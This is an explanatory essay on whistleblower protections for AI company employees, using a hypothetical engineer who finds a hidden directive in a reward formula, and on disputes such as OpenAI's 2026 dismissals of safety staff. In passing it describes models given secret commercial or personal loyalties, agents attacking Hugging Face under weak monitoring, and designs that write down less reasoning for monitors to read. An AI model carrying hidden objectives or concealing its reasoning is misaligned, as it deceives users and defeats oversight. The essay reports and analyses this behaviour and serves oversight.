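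The rules on talking to staff may be the biggest weakness, because an employee who knows about a hidden directive could save an assessor months of searching. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

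OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Under Apollo's terms, assessors cannot publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can disclose the refusal. These terms protect the company against rumours, and a determined assessor might still use a tip to find the right log entry. But if Ines worked under these rules and wanted to tell an assessor about the hotel bonus, her employer would learn of the conversation before it got under way.

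## Which reports by employees does the law protect?

Ines could first take the hotel bonus to a manager, a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist rather than an outside assessor. A *protected disclosure* is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. Whether hers counts depends on what she reports, whom she tells and how good her reasons are for believing it. Most whistleblower laws cover reports that somebody has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that such laws did not help AI employees who feared risks that were not yet illegal. Hiding an objective from colleagues is not generally illegal either, so Ines usually needs to report some further wrong to be protected.

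### California's law for frontier developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

The law gives its widest protection to "covered employees", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include tampering with a model's weights that leads to injury or property damage, and a loss of control that leads to injury or death. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who tunes reward formulas may not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope ambiguous and notes that the rules apply only to people whose employment contracts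 are under California law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and an analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), one of the two things a covered employee may report is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or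 by evading the control of its developer or user. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025) shows that a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

The other kind of protected report concerns violations of SB 53 itself. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the main duties of large developers are to publish and implement a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. LawAI explains that all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, because the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports lawbreaking.

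A covered employee may make either kind of report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or ordinary colleagues.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reports every month on the investigation, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" to report to an official. An employee with weak evidence therefore has a stronger legal position if she reports inside the company, though she may feel safer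 reporting outside it.

If the company punishes her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking a proper time limit for claims and set of remedies. That is a little harsh, since a court can award her lawyers' fees and order the company to temporarily stop retaliating, and she keeps her remedies under other laws. But the section itself does not set damages.

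### Europe since August 2026

The European Union's general whistleblower law is the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states put into effect through their own legislation. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026.

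The EU directive protects many more people than SB 53. Koivula and Koch list employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers. But the directive has no equivalent of California's catastrophic-risk category, and a danger that breaks no EU rule generally falls outside it. Its definition of "breach" includes conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, which may help with a cleverly disguised internal directive.

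So the protection depends on what the AI Act requires. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office can now enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models and the Act's bans on certain practices. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

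One of those duties bears directly on hidden objectives. The provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, and an annex to the Act lists what belongs in it, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". If a developer trains such a model to favour somebody and leaves this out of the documentation, it has probably broken the Act, even if nobody has suffered any harm yet. California's law contains nothing so specific. (The Act exempts some openly released models from this duty.)

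The directive distinguishes between internal reports, reports to an authority and public disclosure. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. The directive encourages employees to use it first if they think the employer will deal with the problem and not retaliate, but they can go straight to the authorities, for example if they think the internal channel is compromised.

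An employee who goes public, for example by talking to a journalist, normally keeps the protection only if an authority has already received a report and failed to take appropriate action, usually within three months. She can skip the report to an authority if she has good reason to believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, that the report would bring retaliation, or that it would achieve little because someone may destroy the evidence. The last reason could well apply to a hidden directive, since an insider who can add a line to a reward formula can usually delete it too. But the employee would have to persuade a court afterwards that her fear was reasonable.

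The AI Office opened its own reporting tool before the protection began. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* describes how the tool accepts reports in any official EU language and any relevant format, and lets anonymous whistleblowers answer follow-up questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within fourteen whether the matter is within its powers, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes two other channels, one for complaints from people and organisations in general and one for businesses that build on another company's general-purpose model. The business channel could be useful if a customer notices before an employee does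 that a model favours someone.

### The bill in Congress

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. House bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. It would protect reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths.

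The permitted recipients are regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors, and people in the company with the authority to deal with the problem. The list again omits journalists. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation for her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the employer could not force her into arbitration first.

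Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify gaps, among them evaluators contracted to test models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The problem with evaluators seems to lie in the bill's definition of an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. If a developer pays a testing organisation, which pays the tester, the developer may not be the tester's employer and could end the contract in revenge. (Koch, of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, helped to write this analysis, the article by Sayidali and colleagues and the EU guide with Koivula, so the three are not independent assessments.)

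The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has had bipartisan support from the start, with sponsors including the Republicans Chuck Grassley and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before a new Congress begins in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then control both chambers, but that it is not yet clear what they will do about AI.

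Whistleblower protection is also now part of a dispute over state AI laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a section against retaliation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the same draft would freeze state AI laws for three years. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A version that one of its authors circulated in November would exempt state laws that are more protective. If Congress overrode SB 53's duties but left its whistleblower section in place, employees would keep the right to report violations, but far less conduct would count as a violation.

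A 2026 Utah bill would have given whistleblowers the right to sue, but it failed in the state senate after the White House called it unfixable.

Employees in New York and Illinois can use older laws that apply to every industry, whatever their states' frontier-AI laws provide. New York's Labor Law protects a worker who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Since 2025, Illinois's Whistleblower Act has protected workers who believe in good faith that they are reporting a similar danger. Neither law requires 50 possible victims, so an engineer worried about a danger that breaks no law may have better protection in New York than at a frontier developer in California. Favouring a hotel chain would still not qualify, because it endangers nobody's health or safety.

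### Trade secrets, investors and classified work

Even if the law protects Ines from dismissal, her employer might still be able to sue her for taking the formula. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So she can show the formula to a lawyer and ask whether the bonus is legal. She cannot rely on this immunity if she gives the formula to a newspaper or an evaluator, or if she suspects that the bonus is harmful but doesn't suspect that it is illegal. The Act also doesn't excuse unlawful access to a file.

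Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede communication with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. The rule could protect a report about a hidden directive if the directive made a company's statement to investors false, for instance a statement that its assistant had no commercial bias. The SEC may also pay a reward if the information leads to large enough penalties, whereas the pending AI bill offers no reward. The rule concerns contact with the SEC, so it would not by itself release a former employee from a promise not to criticise the company in public.

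Employees who do classified work have separate, narrower channels for reporting, because disclosing classified information to someone without clearance can be a crime even if the information reveals wrongdoing. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has fourteen days to decide whether it appears credible. They can then take it to the intelligence committees of Congress. Despite its title, the Act did not forbid reprisals, and Congress added protections against them later.

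A different statute, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, protects employees of military contractors who report legal violations or abuse of authority connected with a defence contract, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. They can report to Congress, an inspector general, officials who oversee the contract, or the company's own investigators. The statute does not cover work for intelligence agencies.

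Both chambers have voted to widen these rules. The Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* in May, and the House unanimously passed its own bill in July and sent it to the Senate, according to *Senate Mulls Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors*. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* describes a ban on retaliation against contractors who refuse to break the law, and a rule that a non-disclosure agreement cannot waive their rights. The bill would also make clear that government officials have no authority to ask a contractor to retaliate. That could matter to an engineer whose employer is eager to please the government because it is the company's largest customer.

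### The hotel bonus in California and Europe

Suppose that Ines has now read the formula and found the bonus. In California, SB 53's protections do not apply to her, because a travel website that ranks hotels has not trained a frontier model. She has to rely on the state's general law, under which she needs reasonable cause to believe that the bonus breaks some law, but doesn't need to be certain that a court would agree. If the chain paid for its placement and the site presents its rankings as impartial, she can point to the laws against deceiving consumers. She could then report to the Attorney General, the Federal Trade Commission or the head of compliance.

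Her case is even clearer in the EU. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that conceal a payment for higher ranking, and the Whistleblower Directive covers consumer protection. Her case does not involve the AI Act, and the AI Office would probably reply that the matter was outside its powers, so the natural recipient of her report is a national consumer authority.

If the chain paid nothing and the sales director arranged the bonus as a favour to a friend, Ines can still point to any public promise that the site ranks hotels on their merits. If the site has made no such promise, she may have no legal violation to report in either place. Her employer may then be free to dismiss her for complaining, even though travellers get slightly worse hotels and the engineers work towards an objective they never agreed to.

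Suppose instead that Ines works for a large frontier developer in California whose general-purpose assistant secretly recommends the chain because of the same bonus. SB 53 applies to her employer, but its duties concern catastrophic risks, not commercial honesty, and a bad hotel recommendation is far from catastrophic. She would again have to rely on consumer law. In the EU, however, the developer must document what the model is designed to optimise for. If the documentation omits the bonus, Ines can report that to the AI Office, whether or not the chain paid.

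If the reward instead benefits the company's chief executive, and only makes the model speak well of him, it injures nobody and may break no American law. The February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt protected Elon Musk in much the same way. This is the kind of hidden directive with the most evidence from a real product, yet Ines would have little protection in California if she reported it. The EU's documentation rule would still help her.

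A broad loyalty, under which the model would look for ways to increase the chief executive's power, comes closer to meeting the definition of a catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that evades its developer's control, but the company could argue that a model obeying its chief executive is still under that control. Ines could answer that the model evades its users' control, which the definition also covers. She would still have to connect the loyalty to a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, in an incident on the required scale. A formula that rewards loyalty to one man does not establish that connection on its own. She also might not count as a covered employee.

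Ines's better argument is probably that the company broke its own safety framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it governs itself internally and how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, including by insiders, and then to follow what it has published. If the framework promises that two people outside the project will approve every change to a reward formula, and the chief executive bypassed them, Ines can report a violation without proving that anyone would have died, and she doesn't have to be a covered employee. A violation of a vague framework would be much harder to show, so a company that wants to avoid such reports has a reason to promise little.

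The chief executive's involvement also affects where she should report. Her managers ultimately answer to him. If she is a covered employee and accuses him through the anonymous channel, the law keeps her report out of his quarterly briefing. The other officers will still receive it, and one of them may tell him. She can avoid that risk by reporting to the Attorney General or, in Europe, to the AI Office.

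Finally, the model may run inside a government. If the government is the victim because the developer sold it a model that secretly serves the chief executive, Ines may have stronger protection than before. In the United States, a defence contractor's employee can report a violation of law related to the contract. If the company lied to get paid, the False Claims Act may let her sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of what it recovers. The Legal 500 describes that route, although its example is a company that exaggerates its use of AI. The formula may be unclassified if she found it on the company's own servers, but the government's use of the model may be classified, so she should ask a lawyer before describing that use to anyone.

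Employees have much less protection if the government wants the hidden objective. California excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the Whistleblower Directive leaves the rules on classified information to other laws. An engineer who learned that Google's models were helping with lawful surveillance under the 2026 Pentagon contract would have nothing illegal to report, even if she objected to it. If she believed the surveillance was unlawful, she could report it, but only to people with the right clearance if it was classified.

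### Holding only a fragment

In all these examples, Ines can see the whole formula. In a compartmentalised project, she might see only the term "partner value", while other people have the hotel list and the contract. None of them might know enough to be reasonably sure that anything is wrong.

The laws do not require her to be right or to have proof. Under the EU directive, she can report reasonable suspicions and attempts to conceal a breach. In California, she needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation or a danger. An unexplained term in a formula probably falls short under either law on its own, because most such terms are innocent. If one chain's hotels also jumped forty places and a manager ordered her to stop asking, she would have much stronger evidence, even without having seen the contract.

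An employee who looks for the missing information herself can lose her protection. If she opens a file outside her compartment, the company can say that it dismissed her for breaking the security rules and not for reporting. In California, the company could win its case on that ground, but it would have to show that it would have dismissed anyone for the same thing. The EU directive gives whistleblowers more protection. They aren't liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime, which unauthorised access to a computer system can be.

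Employees also take a risk when they share what they know with each other. Suppose a colleague in sales knows about the contract. He and Ines have the full story between them, but neither manages the other or has the authority to investigate. When Ines describes the formula to him, she is therefore not reporting to a permitted recipient under California's rules, and she may also be breaking the need-to-know rule. The law would protect either of them for telling the right official the complete story, but not for the conversation they need to piece it together.

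They can avoid this problem by separately taking their fragments to someone who may hear both. A lawyer or a regulator can do so in confidence, and the trade-secret immunity covers disclosure to the lawyer if they suspect a violation. The AI Office is particularly useful because it can demand the documents that Ines has never seen. She only has to give the office enough reason to ask what "partner value" rewards and who requested it, without explaining the whole scheme.

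California's safeguard for reports about senior people is also weaker when the employee doesn't know who was responsible. The company must withhold a report from an officer only if the employee has accused that officer. Suppose Ines reports a suspicious reward term through the anonymous channel without knowing that the chief executive ordered it. Her report may reach him in the next quarterly briefing. He will not see her name, but in a compartment of six people he may be able to guess it. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by having an independent director read each report first, find out who ordered the change, and then decide which officers should see the report.

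## What has happened to AI employees who spoke up?

Since 2024, some AI employees who raised concerns have lost their jobs or risked large sums of money, while many others have criticised their employers in public and kept working. In the best-known disputed dismissals, all at OpenAI, the company gave reasons other than the employees' concerns. Most of the people who spoke up objected to weak security, reckless speed or models that are hard to monitor, and hardly any reported a hidden objective. Two earlier cases, the 2018 Dragonfly leak and Liz O'Sullivan's 2019 letter at Clarifai, did concern a system's purpose.

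It also matters whom an employee told. Ines could complain to her managers, report the hotel bonus to an authority, show the formula to an outside expert or criticise the company in public. People call all of these whistleblowing, but an employer has different grounds for objecting to each. Neither a complaint inside the company nor a public opinion about AI in general reveals anything to a rival, but an outside expert can rarely help without hearing some details.

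### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against training AGI in secret, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after the coverage, and The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that it has since removed the policy. A departing employee who had discovered a hidden directive would have faced the same choice as Kokotajlo, and many would probably have signed.

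That June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. That complaint is a little unfair to people who believed their contracts forbade them from giving details, but without details readers could not judge how serious the concerns were.

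A similar clause caused a dispute at Google DeepMind in London two years later. After Sofia Liguori told the BBC in October 2026 that she could never criticise Google, colleagues checked their contracts and some found the same lifetime ban. Andreas Kirsch, who had also resigned, posted the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024 and pointed out that it had no exception for protected disclosures. He says he had raised this in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing had changed. The Washington Post then reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports one employee's argument that the public often has no other way to learn about AI's harms.

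Google partly gave way. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and on 3 November a spokesperson said new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment. But IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* notes that existing contracts stay as they are. The employees have good reason to want those contracts amended, because Google could withdraw its promise more easily than it could undo an amendment.

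British law already voids such a clause to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. The clause could still restrict criticism of lawful conduct, such as a military contract or an undisclosed commercial favour. One employee told the Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Google may just have been slow to revise an old template, but the clause will still keep worried employees quiet.

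### Complaints to managers and directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves. By his own account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo warning that the company needed to better protect its model weights and techniques from espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Human resources officially warned him for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. In interviews before his dismissal, the company asked him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

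OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

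Both sides seem to agree that he sent something out of the company, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether it was the real reason. Outsiders cannot settle the first point without the document. On the second, the warning over the memo makes his suspicion reasonable, but the account of that warning also comes from him. If his account is accurate, the warning is troubling even if the leak was genuine, because reprimanding people for writing to a company's directors discourages the one kind of complaint that can bypass its chief executive.

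In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. The timing is weak evidence, because raising concerns is a safety executive's job and a dismissal at any time would follow some complaint.

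Managers can also ignore a complaint. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees reportedly told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is indirect. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes it from a letter by members of Congress, which cites The New York Times.

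The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, studied six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six people complained internally before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something. Complaints that succeed internally or that people abandon rarely become public, so these cases are better evidence that publicity can work than that it usually does.

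### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They were the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and a programme manager, Jasmine Wang. The newspaper's later investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals.

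Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the text.

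Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak corresponded with him on both OpenAI's internal Slack and the messaging app Signal.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", but the company opened an investigation into the leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

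OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it claimed to have found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in a letter the three had published the day before. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune there had been a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI has not publicly said what any of the three disclosed.

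The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's stated offence was repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with it, but if so, the company has not explained what.

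Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That may be so, but they were a bad choice for anyone who might later have to prove that his messages contained no secrets. Neither side can now produce the deleted messages to support its account.

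Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal, so OpenAI's vagueness is not an admission. The researchers gave more specific accounts under their own names, but they also have reputations to defend. On the public evidence, contact with outside experts more likely than not contributed to at least two of the dismissals. It is much less certain that this contact broke a clear rule. The researchers say in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on.

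Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for doing so. The accusation goes too far, since a company can welcome evaluators and still decide what they may see. But it has to tell employees where the limit is before it punishes them for crossing it. (Turner is the researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, and Koch founded AIWI, so neither is a detached observer.)

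In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. The three also wanted clear rules for working with outside organisations. OpenAI's November terms for Apollo, which restrict assessors' conversations with staff, are clearer but stricter than what Korbak had.

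None of the three accused OpenAI of giving a model a hidden objective. Their concern is still relevant because reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch a secret loyalty, and colleagues can read less of that reasoning if the model writes less of it down.

### Warnings in public

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading companies, including OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives". METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, but the report was already public. Coxon was giving his opinion on the risks of AI in general, and he disclosed no hidden objective at Anthropic. Soon afterwards, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, though nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation changed either man's mind.

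Later that month David Robinson left OpenAI's safety systems team. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

People who still worked at the companies spoke out too. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development, and guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of the staff at the leading companies. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, about three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

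OpenAI presumably had many other signatories to choose from if it had wanted to punish opinions, which supports its claim that the dismissals were not about speaking out, at least in the sense of posting on X. But we can't infer much from the petition about how a company would treat someone who revealed a hidden directive, because a general warning about extinction reveals no company secret. If Ines announced that her model favours one hotel chain, she would be publishing a confidential fact that could drive away her employer's customers.

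Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections work because companies fear losing the people they need. This fits OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements and Google's partial retreat in London. But Google kept its classified Pentagon contract despite a letter from hundreds of employees, so the fear of losing staff seems to have limited influence when a large customer is involved.

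### Reports to authorities

Much less is known about reports to authorities, partly because regulators keep them confidential. The clearest public example is whistleblowers' 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. By then OpenAI had already backed down under pressure from the press, so the case shows little about what the SEC could have achieved alone.

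People who go to an authority have usually told their employer first. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites the SEC's report for 2021, in which three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had first raised the matter inside their organisations. The awards covered any industry and went only to people whose information had proved useful, so the proportion among AI employees may differ.

The congressional inquiry into the October dismissals shows why officials need such reports. On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which the lawmakers had to learn about from a newspaper. Similarly, officials won't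 know to ask for the formula that contains a hidden directive unless they have heard of the directive.

### What companies promise

*A Right to Warn* makes four demands of AI companies. One is that they give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, including any that take away vested pay. OpenAI has done this with its exit terms, and Google has partly done so. Another is that they provide an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and an independent body of experts. California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for some employees, but no leading company appears to offer an anonymous route to independent experts.

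Their third demand was a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets. OpenAI says it has such a culture, but Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. Finally, they asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. No leading company appears to have agreed to this, understandably, since the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. Yet this demand would matter most to somebody with proof of a hidden directive that the directors had chosen to ignore.

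OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to employees. The Chinese company Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. When AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepMind and Mistral, it found a public policy only at OpenAI. Anthropic has since published one, and OpenAI has updated its policy. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

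AIWI's ratings measure only transparency, and a published policy can still be a bad one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its whistleblowing channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. A lawyer in that position might handle a report about a junior employee well, but would have a conflict of interest if the report accused the chief executive.

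There is little good evidence about what staff think of these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that many do not know about, understand or trust the channels. One expected reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another said that managers automatically found out who had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a group that campaigns for whistleblowers.

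AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger, anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, but have not yet published results. Respondents choose whether to take part and need not name their employer, so the survey will not reliably show which company treats critics best. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a separate study that puts the share who stay quiet about safety out of fear for their reputations at 82%. This is not necessarily the share who would hide a serious discovery, since someone who says nothing in a meeting may still write to a manager afterwards.

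The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports they receive, what they change in response and how many employees leave after making one. None of the six that AIWI rated did so, although about half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing. A low number of reports would not necessarily be a good sign. Researchers at George Washington University examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and lawsuits. Seeing that most people who reported a problem last year still worked at the travel site would give Ines a better reason to come forward than any promise in its policy.
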